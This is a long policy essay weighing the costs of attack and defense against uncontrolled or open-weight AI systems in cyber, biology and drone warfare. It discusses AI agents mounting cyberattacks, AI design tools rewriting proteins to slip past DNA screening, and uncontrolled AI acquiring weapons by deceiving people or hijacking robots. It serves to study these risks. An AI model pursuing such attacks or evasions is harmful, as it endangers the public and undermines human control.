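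Attacks by AI agents have therefore risen from a very low starting point. It is harder to say whether total attacks have risen as much as fixes. Disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but agent attacks are described only as "numerous", which can't be compared with that figure. Some agent attacks may also have replaced attacks that people would have carried out by hand. Mosk's data, which ran into October, showed no clear rise in exploited flaws at the large software firms, but the newer attacks fall mainly on organizations that have not installed fixes or secured their systems. Most likely, the rate of attempted attacks has risen a good deal, and the number of seriously harmful attacks has risen by less.

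### Which targets would change the answer

So far, the cyber harm of 2026 is damage that society can absorb and repair. The PaperCut victims can reset passwords and rebuild servers. The largest reported loss of the autumn was a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which Lambert considers a poor indicator because that industry has always suffered large thefts. Economies have recovered from worse harm, such as NotPetya, malware that Russia released against Ukraine in 2017 and that spread around the world and cost more than $10 billion. Harm of this kind can be weighed against an open model's benefits and need not count against the tolerable number.

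That would change if attackers disabled essential services in many places at once. Engineers restored power after attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016 cut off electricity to hundreds of thousands of people, but repair depends on a limited number of experts. If a country has five teams and each needs a week to restore a utility, ten simultaneous attacks would take two weeks to repair and a hundred would take 20. People can manage without clean water or electricity for a few days, but many would die during an outage of several months. The agents that entered 11 organizations in 26 seconds showed that one person can now break into many places almost simultaneously, although getting into an office network is much easier than disabling a power station.

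Suppliers that many organizations share are another such target, since one corrupted update could disable hospitals, banks and airports together. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused widespread outages by accident in July 2024. AI developers' computers matter because thieves could copy an unreleased model from them. That would add to the number of uncontrolled capable systems, and the model might be useful for attacks outside software.

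States carry out most of the known attacks on essential services, and they need open models less than criminals do. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about three quarters involved states. Governments have reasons to hold back, including fear of retaliation. US intelligence agencies think China has gained access to American infrastructure networks so that it could disrupt them in a major crisis. Such operations now take months to prepare, and Withers warns that full automation could make them fast enough to support a surprise military attack.

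Criminals have less to fear from retaliation but usually lack the detailed knowledge of industrial machinery that made Stuxnet so expensive. If open models start to supply it, the cyber term in the calculation of the tolerable number could grow quickly. CISA mentioned critical infrastructure among the November victims, but this does not show that open models have started to supply that knowledge, because an attacker can get into a power company's office network without being able to affect its generators.

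## How do the costs of attack and defense compare in biology?

In biology, defenders have the advantage until a dangerous pathogen gets out, and attackers have it afterward. An attacker has to complete a series of physical steps, and governments and companies can guard some of them cheaply. But a pathogen that passes easily between people spreads without further work by the attacker, and defenders then have to reach billions of people.

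A software company can write a fix once and send it to every customer overnight, but protecting people from a disease takes a separate vaccine dose or mask for each person. Somebody has to make and deliver each one and persuade the person to use it. At $30 per person, protecting eight billion people would cost $240 billion. A pandemic can cost far more. In early 2022, the International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024.

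The attacker's cost per success depends on how often attempts fail. Suppose each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Attackers would then collectively spend an average of $10 billion per pandemic. A safeguard that stops 90% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed raises this to $100 billion. The safeguard might cost only a few million dollars a year, so guarding the early steps can be very cost-effective.

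### Many weak attackers and a few strong ones

The number of steps also affects who is likely to succeed. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modeled a biological attack as a chain of independent steps. An actor's chance of completing one step depends on its power, meaning its skill, money and equipment. The chance follows an S-shaped curve, which is close to zero for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off for strong ones. If the chance at each step is p, the chance of completing all N steps is

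p^N

The model also assumes that power follows a power law, with a great many weak actors and very few strong ones.

A simplified example has 10,000 weak actors, each with a 10 percent chance of succeeding at each step, and ten strong actors, each with a 90 percent chance. The table shows the expected number of successes if every actor tries once.

| Number of steps | Successes by weak actors | Successes by strong actors | Strong actors' share |
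|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 | 87% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 98% |

With five steps, almost every success comes from a strong actor, even though weak actors outnumber strong ones a thousand to one. If AI made two of the five steps trivial for everyone, expected successes by weak actors would rise a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10, while those by strong actors would rise by only about a quarter.

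Some steps are usually harder than others, and Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest step limits who can succeed the most. Suppose a weak actor has a one-in-a-million chance of completing one step. Even if AI made every other step certain to work, the expected number of successes among 10,000 such actors would be only 0.01.

AI can most easily help with steps that people do on a computer, such as finding information, planning and design. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can carry out some biological design work by themselves. This opens the work to more people and lets experts test far more designs. AI gives less help with obtaining materials or working in a laboratory, although Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* warns that robots and automated laboratories could reduce the skill this work requires.

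Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argued that finding out whether a new organism will spread is so hard that it rules out weak actors. Spread depends mostly on the people, animals and places the organism encounters, so nobody can predict it from the organism's design, however good their AI is. Finding out takes a large and expensive research program. Montague estimated that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. He concluded that only well-funded groups that intend harm can create a new pathogen capable of a global catastrophe, and that governments should look for these groups' large programs instead of restricting what thousands of ordinary biologists can do.

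If he is right, AI that coaches beginners adds little to the risk of the worst attacks. His argument is weaker for pathogens already known to spread. Montague replied that the world would respond much faster to a familiar disease, because it would already have tests, treatments and often a vaccine. But Omicron was a variant of a virus that scientists had studied intensively for two years, and it still spread around the world within weeks. Familiarity with the virus reduced deaths much more than infections.

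### A trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory comes from a randomized trial in Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Of these participants, 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

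The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) achieved. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

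So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks, which the team added after seeing the results, estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Participants who used AI more did not do better, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong.

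The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Both choices probably made success more common than it would be for someone working alone in secret. However, participants could work only four hours a day and had only four hours of training in using AI.

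METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published an account by one of the trial's organizers (METR 2026). The result surprised most experts and led several of them to lower their estimates of the risk. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. The organizer proposed such trials about every six months, so that companies could tighten their safeguards if a trial revealed a problem. He noted that this works only if a release can be reversed, so it would not work for an open-weight model.

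### What stronger models can do

By December 2026, the models in the trial were well over a year old. Later assessments cover much stronger models, but they rely mostly on written plans and digital tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, describes a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital tasks relevant to biosecurity as beginners with only the internet. The review concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

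Anthropic became more worried in its assessments of its own models during 2026. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic judged that the later Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

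These judgments are consistent with the trial, because they concern newer models and because a company that adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out danger will sometimes add them too early. The judgment about Mythos 5 without safeguards matters most here, because someone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. If open models trail in biology by the six or seven months that Barry found for cyber, some could match Mythos 5 in biology in the first half of 2027.

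Before releasing its model Beam, the open-model company Reflection ran a trial comparing how much Beam and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, helped beginners. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model materially helps beginners, but the evidence is too weak to support this. The sample was small, one participant's result was far from the others, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Such a trial might have shown which model helped more, but it could not establish that neither helped materially.

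Experts also disagree about how much protection the need for hands-on skill provides. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely on it too heavily. They cite, among other examples, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemistry to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can succeed, but chemistry differs from virology, and we can infer little from one success about how many others tried and failed. According to Second Thoughts, people who work in laboratories and national security tend to see AI-assisted biological weapons as less imminent than the public debate suggests.

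### From skill to yearly risk

A large increase in skill may lead to a smaller increase in risk, because an attacker needs more than skill. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful.

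In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) broke the risk from lone attackers and very small groups into six factors, including how many people have the skill, how many would try and how often a release would become an epidemic. He then supposed that AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a dangerous virus and helped attackers plan.

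| | Without this AI | With this AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make such a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90 percent range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, mainly because Righetti assumed that most of the newly capable people were less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates. Eleven reviewers, five of them forecasters with strong records, gave slightly lower estimates, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. All these estimates rest heavily on judgment, and the ranges are so wide that the high end of the range without AI is above the central estimate with AI.

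Righetti's central estimate without AI is higher than the yearly limit of 0.1 percent used in the earlier examples. The comparison is a little unfair, since society could recover from most of the epidemics in his model. Still, anyone who accepts both the estimate and the limit must conclude that biological defenses were inadequate even without AI.

His figures also show why the number of copies can be misleading in biology. If one open-weight model gives everyone the same help, a second model with the same abilities adds very little. The attempt rate then depends more on how many people are willing to attack than on how many downloads there are.

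### Screening orders for DNA

Most people who want a long piece of synthetic DNA order it from a company. Many companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening adds a safeguard at one of the physical steps of an attack. It costs little because two nonprofits offer free screening software, so a company pays mainly for staff to investigate suspicious orders.

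Some people see such checks as an alternative to restricting AI. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, an essay from the early debate about open models, argued that governments can regulate specialized equipment and services but cannot control software without very intrusive enforcement. It proposed mandatory screening of DNA orders, export controls on the machines that make DNA, and identity checks at laboratories that customers operate remotely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also recommends worldwide screening to build a "defenders' advantage", but in combination with safeguards on the AI models.

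AI has made the screening harder. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. Before publishing, the team worked with the software's developers on an update, and the updated programs caught on average about 97 percent of the rewritten sequences most likely to still work. The team ran the test entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have been harmful. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have since outperformed the typical human expert on a test of evading such screening.

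The update resembles a software patch, and defenders completed it in months. But screening has a larger weakness in that many countries do not require it. By a common estimate, companies that have agreed to screen make up about 80 percent of the market. If a determined buyer can find a company in the other 20 percent, raising detection from 97 to 99 percent at the companies that screen achieves very little. A law requiring the remaining companies to screen would do more.

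Safeguards on the AI design tools are much weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3 percent had any safeguards. Another study it cites found that 23 percent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and more than 60 percent of those were fully open source. Once people have downloaded a tool, the physical steps are among the few places left to add safeguards.

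### What works against an unknown pathogen

Once a pathogen is spreading, a defense is much more useful if it works before anyone knows what the pathogen is.

| Defense | When people must pay for it | Does it work against an unknown pathogen? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Before an attack | Poorly, unless it resembles something on the list |
| Broad genetic monitoring | Before, and every year | Yes, but it only gives a warning |
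| Protective masks | Before, as a stockpile | Yes, if it spreads through the air |
| Cleaner indoor air | Years before | Yes, if it spreads through indoor air |
| Vaccines | Mostly after | No, until researchers design and test one |

Vaccines offer the most lasting protection, but they take a long time to reach people. Researchers designed the first COVID-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. Regulators in Western countries began authorizing them that December, after the US government had committed more than $10 billion to the effort. About half of the world's population had received a full initial course by the end of 2021.

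An international campaign aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, but even that might be too slow for a fast-spreading pathogen. Scientists identified Omicron in late November 2021, and the share of Americans whose blood showed signs of a past infection rose from about 34 percent that December to about 58 percent the following February. AI could speed up design and analysis, but factories still have to produce the doses, and researchers still have to wait to see how they affect trial participants.

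Early detection gives the other defenses more time. Ordinary tests look for particular diseases, so they can miss a new one. Laboratories can instead read all the genetic material in wastewater and look for any sequence that keeps becoming more common. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found two weeks earlier will have infected about 1/25 as many people. The monitoring has to run every year, including the many when it finds nothing, and it helps only if governments act on the warning.

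Masks can protect people from the first day of an outbreak. A good reusable respirator costs roughly $30 and lasts for years. US workplace safety regulators assume that a properly fitted one covering the nose and mouth cuts the harmful particles a person breathes in by 90 percent. Giving one to each of 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, about 0.01 percent of the IMF's estimate of what COVID-19 cost the world.

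But the masks have to exist before the outbreak. In March 2020, the US national stockpile held only about 12 million standard hospital disposable respirators, while officials thought the country might need up to 3.5 billion in a year. Governments find it hard to keep paying for protection that nobody is using. The White House's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut $361 million, more than a third, from the main US agency that funds medical defenses against pandemics and biological attacks.

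Cleaner indoor air requires no effort from the people it protects. Building owners can bring in more outside air, filter indoor air or install ultraviolet lamps that kill microbes. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, lamps using a type of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin cut the level of live airborne bacteria by more than 98 percent. Researchers are still studying the long-term effects, including those of the ozone the lamps produce. Upgrading buildings is slow because there are so many rooms. At an assumed $1,000 each, treating 50 million rooms would cost $50 billion. But unlike a stockpile, cleaner air also reduces ordinary infections every winter.

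### Could cheap protection reverse the balance?

One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that biology favors attack. The lead times above support this view once an attack has begun, if people rely mainly on vaccines. An attacker can choose the pathogen and when to release it, while the defender learns of both afterward and needs months to respond.

The opposing view is that defenders can rely on physical barriers instead. A pathogen has to get into the body, and a filter stops particles whatever genes they carry. GCSP's *Delay, Detect, Defend* recommended protective equipment for essential workers and germicidal lights, partly because an attacker cannot easily design around them. A pathogen that AI had made harder for the immune system to recognize would be no better at getting through a filter.

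Such barriers do not have to be perfect, because an epidemic shrinks whenever each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose each case normally leads to three more, and masks and cleaner air each halve transmission. With only one of these measures, each case leads to 1.5 more and the epidemic keeps growing, so either could look like a failure if tried alone. With both, each case leads to 0.75 more and the epidemic dies out, with 100 cases leading to about 300 more in total. This resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that defenses gain most when they come close to full coverage.

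A more contagious pathogen is much harder to stop. If each case normally leads to 12 more, measures such as masks and clean air have to block about 92 percent of transmission to keep an outbreak from growing. That is difficult because people take off their masks to eat and spend time at home with their families. Masks and clean air also do little against diseases that spread through food, water or insects. Poor countries may be unable to afford either, and an outbreak that continues there can spread back to other countries.

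Physical protection could therefore shift the advantage from attackers to defenders for many airborne pathogens, at a small cost compared with that of a pandemic. Few countries have bought it, so for now most of the protection comes from the difficulty of the attacker's early steps, which better AI may reduce. A reserve of respirators looks like the best first purchase, since a government could build one within a year or two and it would also help in a natural pandemic.

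### Mirror bacteria

The hardest case for this strategy is mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things have a handedness, like a left or right glove, and all known life uses the same versions. Mirror bacteria would be made of the opposite ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune defenses of people, animals and plants, because those defenses often recognize molecules by their shape. Viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to attack them. The group, which included researchers who had once hoped to create mirror cells, recommended that nobody do so without strong evidence that it was safe.

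Critics question whether mirror bacteria could survive in the wild, where much of the food would have the wrong handedness. The scientists replied that some nutrients have no handedness and might be enough to sustain them. Researchers can't safely settle the question by releasing the bacteria. There is also a dispute about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some chemists fear that broad restrictions would block harmless work on these molecules. Others want to prohibit the intermediate steps that would make a complete mirror cell much easier to build.

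Montague expects most new organisms to fail outside the laboratory, which gives some reason to doubt the danger. But he assumes that an organism would need careful adjustment to spread widely, while the warning about mirror bacteria is that one general property might be enough. If so, a well-meaning laboratory could cause a catastrophe by accident, which Montague's model rules out.

Filters and respirators would still stop mirror bacteria, because they do not depend on chemistry that recognizes a particular shape. They could protect people inside buildings, but not forests, farms or wild animals. If the bacteria became established in soil and water, people might need this protection permanently, but masks are practical mainly for emergencies lasting months. Some existing antibiotics might work, and chemists could develop others, but nobody could treat a whole ecosystem with them.

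Attack with mirror bacteria is still extremely expensive because no laboratory knows how to make one. The scientists thought in 2024 that doing so was at least a decade away, though faster AI-assisted research could shorten that. Once someone published a working method, the cost of repeating it would fall, while the cost of defense might have no upper limit. The cheapest defense is not to do the work, which requires agreement among the fairly small number of laboratories that could attempt it. That agreement will be harder to maintain if capable AI systems eventually let many more people do the research.

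## How do the costs of attack and defense compare in physical conflict?

In physical conflict, an attacker has to build, move and launch a separate weapon for nearly every target, so the cost of an attack rises with the damage it does. Cheap weapons can still be expensive to stop. Military analysts measure this with the cost-exchange ratio, the cost of stopping one attacking weapon divided by the cost of that weapon. When the ratio is above 1, the defender pays more than the attacker.

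Two recent wars provide prices for attack and defense with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies into its target and explodes. Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in 2025, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*. Iran used the same family of drones against the Gulf states after the United States and Israel attacked it on February 28, 2026.

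### From missiles to interceptor drones

CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* puts the price of a Shahed drone at $35,000, though the estimates it reviewed ranged from $20,000 to $80,000. The table shows the price of several defenses divided by $35,000. The defense prices come from CSIS, Just Security and Roberts's *Fences Not F-35s* (2026).

| Defense | Cost | Cost-exchange ratio |
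|---|---|---|
| Two Patriot missiles, the usual practice at valuable sites | $8 million | 229 |
| One older or cheaper Patriot missile | $3 million | 86 |
| One NASAMS missile | $1 million | 29 |
| One engagement by a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun | €4,000 | about 0.1 |
| One Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,500 | 0.07 |

In the first days of the Iran war, the United Arab Emirates relied mainly on missiles to shoot down Iranian drones. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a think tank, estimated that it spent $253 million to $759 million shooting down 506 drones, while Iran spent $11 million to $27 million on the 541 it launched. Her calculation appears in Outside the Beltway's *The Logistics of Massive Air Defense*. Semafor quotes her conclusion that the Emirates spent $20 to $28 for every dollar Iran spent on drones, but dividing her estimates gives a wider range, from about $9 to $69.

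The supply of interceptor missiles limited the defense even more than money did. Roberts reports that Gulf defenses used more than 1,000 Patriot interceptors in ten days, while factories make about 600 of the advanced type a year. Iran can build hundreds of Shahed drones in a week.

Ukraine had faced the same problem and turned to interceptor drones, small aircraft that pilots steer into a Shahed or explode beside it. By February 2026 these accounted for more than 70 percent of the Shaheds brought down over Kyiv, according to Military Times. Each interceptor costs $3,000 to $5,000, so at a success rate of 60 percent, a kill costs $5,000 to $8,300 on average. But the same report says that about 6,300 interceptor flights that month destroyed some 1,500 drones, or one for every 4.2 flights. If every flight used up an interceptor, each kill cost $13,000 to $21,000. That is still less than the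 price of a Shahed, although some of the drones destroyed were cheaper models. Neither estimate includes the cost of the radar, trained crews and software that CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* describes as being as important as the interceptors.

### Faster drones

The share of Russian drones that Ukraine stopped peaked at about 95 percent in May 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. Russia then moved production to jet-powered models, which most interceptor drones could not catch because they reach 500 to 600 kilometers per hour, about three times the speed of a propeller-driven Shahed. Quwa's *Russia's Jet Loitering Munition Output Has Overtaken Its Piston Inventory* puts the price of one jet model at just over $100,000, about twice that of the older drone, and Russia's total launches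 fell as it switched.

The attacker's cost per arrival is a drone's price divided by the share of drones that get through. The table uses assumed prices of $100,000 for a jet drone and $50,000 for other drones. Its interception figures come from Zoria (2026), *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, for September; Katola (2026), *From laser to F-16 cannon*, for October; and Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, for late November.

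| Drone and period | Share that got through | Cost per arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Jet, September | 45% | $222,000 |
| Jet, October | 33% | $300,000 |
| Jet, late November | 23% | $435,000 |
| Other drones, late November | 9% | $556,000 |

At CSIS's lower price for a Shahed, the last figure would be $389,000. In early autumn, Russia therefore gained from paying twice as much per drone, but by the end of November Ukraine had removed most, and perhaps all, of that gain.

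The change also raised Ukraine's costs. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*, puts the cost of stopping one jet drone at $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon, so the ratio runs from 0.02 to 40. Ukraine's missiles could already shoot down jet drones, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* describes the danger that the cheap interceptors would stop working and leave only the missiles. One Ukrainian engineer told the Kyiv Independent that faster interceptors would not cost much more than the current ones. If he is right, the ratio will favor Ukraine again once factories can make enough of them.

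### The value of the target

The cost-exchange ratio leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. Suppose a Shahed has a 10 percent chance of destroying a $1 billion radar. The expected loss is $100 million, so a $4 million missile is worth firing even though it costs 114 times as much as the drone. If the same drone is heading for a $50,000 truck, it makes sense to fire a cheap interceptor or nothing. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*, by the US Army officer Peter Mitchell, argues for comparing the interceptor's price with the expected loss, and adds that there is no cheap way to stop a ballistic missile. A Patriot fired at a drone can't be used against a later ballistic missile, so firing it can cost the defender more than the price of the missile.

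Attackers also care about the target's value. In June 2025, Ukraine's Spiderweb operation used 117 small drones, worth about $117,000 in total, to damage or destroy more than 40 Russian aircraft, which Just Security values at over $7 billion. But as with Stuxnet, the weapon was a small part of the cost. Ukraine's security service spent about a year and a half preparing the operation and had to smuggle the drones deep into Russia.

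### Why area matters

A defender has to protect every place an attacker might choose to strike. Suppose a country has 100 power stations, and an enemy can send 20 Shahed drones at any one of them. If every interceptor drone hits its target, 20 can protect one station. But a typical interceptor has a range of about 25 kilometers, so if the stations are too far apart to share interceptors, the country needs 2,000. These cost $5 million, while the attacker's 20 drones cost $700,000. The defender spends about 7 times as much as the attacker, even though each interceptor costs only 7% as much as the drone it destroys.

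The attacker's advantage shrinks if the attacks continue. Interceptors at the other 99 stations remain available, so the defender replaces only 20 after each raid, for $50,000. After ten raids, the attacker has spent $7 million and the defender about $5.5 million. A large defended area therefore helps a one-time attacker more than it helps a state fighting a long war.

Iran's campaign may be an example of an attacker choosing weaker targets. After the first weeks its launches fell by more than 90 percent, but a larger share of its weapons hit. Roberts notes that later strikes more often hit hotels, ports and energy plants, which were less protected than military bases. He cautions that nobody can yet separate the effect of this shift from the effects of American and Israeli strikes on Iran's launchers.

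Defenders can lower their costs by protecting only what is essential. Roberts recommends putting steel mesh and cables around critical equipment, such as a desalination plant's intake pumps, and using helicopters that can cover several sites.

### Factories, parts and launch sites

A small group could hide a workshop, but repeating Russia's campaign would take an industrial base too large to hide. Russia makes about 3,000 jet drones a month, and IntelliNews' *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* describes satellite images of construction at the factory. According to Zoria, Ukraine's president said that internal Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

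The supply of parts also limits drone production. Ukrainian investigators traced the engines in Russia's jet drones to one company in Shenzhen, and almost 89 percent of Ukraine's drone makers depend on Chinese components. A government that controls a few suppliers could therefore slow many producers. But parts still get past export controls. One study that CSIS cites linked more than 80 percent of the critical circuit boards and guidance systems in Shahed drones to Western suppliers, despite sanctions. A small group needs far fewer parts than Russia does, and its orders would be harder to notice.

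Mitchell points out that the sensors that detect incoming weapons also show where they were launched, which lets the defender strike back. A state can absorb such strikes and keep fighting, but a group hiding in another country can probably launch only one large attack before the police or an army arrive.

A single attack could still do great harm. About 90 percent of the Shaheds in CSIS's data failed to reach their targets, but Ukraine had years of practice at stopping them. If a group launched 20 in a country at peace, most might reach their targets.

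An uncontrolled AI system has the same difficulties. It also has no body, so it would have to get people to build and move its weapons by paying, persuading or deceiving them, and any of them could go to the police.

### Could autonomy put large-scale force within reach of many?

Some people who worry about AI proliferation expect these limits to weaken. A drone can destroy a fixed target worth many times its price. Today's drones usually depend on a pilot or on satellite signals, so defenders can jam them. Drones that steered themselves would not have this weakness, and AI could coordinate them in swarms that concentrate on gaps in the defense. AI might also design much smaller drones. By one rough calculation, a shipping container could hold more than 20 million drones the size of a bumblebee. Because software is cheap to copy, they argue, many groups could then have military power that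 once required an air force.

According to Roberts, Ukraine's experience suggests that jamming and false satellite signals divert about 40 percent of the drones in a large attack. Russia has been adding camera navigation to resist this. If interceptors stop 80 percent of the drones that aren't diverted, 12 percent of the original drones get through. If jamming and false signals diverted none, 20 percent would get through, giving the attacker two thirds more hits for the same money.

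Autonomy would also let one person direct hundreds of drones, though interceptors benefited little from it in early 2026. A Ukrainian commander told Military Times that his pilots mostly flew by hand because the AI features sometimes "just aren't working." Defenders have a strong reason to improve these features, since a person may be too slow to identify a jet drone and assign a weapon to it. Better autonomy could therefore lower costs for both sides.

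The container of tiny drones is much less convincing, because someone would first have to make 20 million of them. Ukraine, which has more than 500 drone companies and spends about 40 percent of its national income on its military, made about 3 million small attack drones in 2025. At that rate, 20 million would take almost seven years. By early 2026 its industry had the capacity to make 8 million a year, but 20 million would still take two and a half years, and bumblebee-sized drones would be harder to build. Even at $10 each, they would cost $200 million.

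States also keep large advantages in defense. Ukraine, for example, can build about 1,000 interceptor drones a day. A state can also place radar across its territory, question suppliers about unusual orders and search buildings. These advantages matter less when a foreign government shelters the attackers. Yemen's Houthi movement controls territory and has received Iranian weapons, and from late 2023 it drove much of the world's container shipping away from the Red Sea. So autonomous weapons may well make small attacks more common and more deadly, but large-scale force still seems to require a state or a state's help.

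Cheaper robots could change the relative costs of attack and defense more than autonomous drones do. A workshop run by robots would need fewer people who might inform on it, though it would still need parts. An AI system might also take over machines that other people own. If a million delivery robots accept updates from one company's server, an attacker who broke into it could control them all without having to build any. The best defense is computer security, since shooting the robots one at a time would come much too late.

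### What this means for the tolerable number

Attackers can rely on copying in software and on contagion in biology, but drones do not multiply in either way. If attackers have a total budget B, each weapon costs c, and a share l gets through, the expected number of hits is

B × l / c

If 1,000 uncontrolled systems each spent $1 million on Shahed drones, they could buy about 28,600 in total. If 10 percent got through air defenses, that would be about 2,900 drones. At the same rate, 5,400 of the 54,000 drones Russia launched in 2025 would have gotten through, and Ukraine suffered badly but kept functioning. All 28,600 might get through against a country with no air defense, but the systems would first have to buy $1 billion worth of weapons without anyone stopping them.

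Ten systems with $100 million each would score as many hits as the thousand. The number of systems the world can tolerate in physical conflict therefore depends mostly on how much money and industry each one controls. If most control little of either, the world can tolerate far more of them in this domain than in biology. Biology would still set the overall limit, however good air defenses became.

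Robots that could build more robots would make something like copying possible in physical conflict. If ten such robots doubled in number every six months, there would be about 10,000 after five years. An attacker's starting budget would no longer limit the size of its attack, though the robots would still need materials and energy, which governments could monitor.

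## Could well-behaved AI systems hold off uncontrolled ones?

Uncontrolled AI systems would exist alongside many others that people still control. The well-behaved systems would probably outnumber the uncontrolled ones, have far more computing power, and have the support of governments and the law. They might therefore contain the uncontrolled systems, much as police and armies contain criminals and hostile states. Critics accept most of these advantages but doubt that defenders could use them freely or quickly enough.

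### The argument from relative power

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, makes the optimistic argument in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), where he deliberately leaves out caveats. His example is North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear bombs. It might have ruled the world with that arsenal 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile actor can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's, so the mere existence of one hostile AI would not be fatal, however intelligent it was.

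Barak uses computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and divides it among attack, defense and ordinary business. Societies stay orderly today because they spend much more on defense and policing than criminals and rogue states spend on attack. AI makes each unit of spending more effective on both sides, so order could last as long as defenders continue to outspend attackers by enough. Barak accepts that the "safe ratios" of defense to attack might change, but gives no figures.

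He also expects well-behaved systems to discover dangerous technologies first, which would give defenders time to prepare. He thinks very large attacks may be disproportionately hard, since killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, used similar reasoning in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a widely read scenario in which hostile AI kills nearly everyone around 2030. Buterin replied that if the strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by then, the second strongest could put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by the same date.

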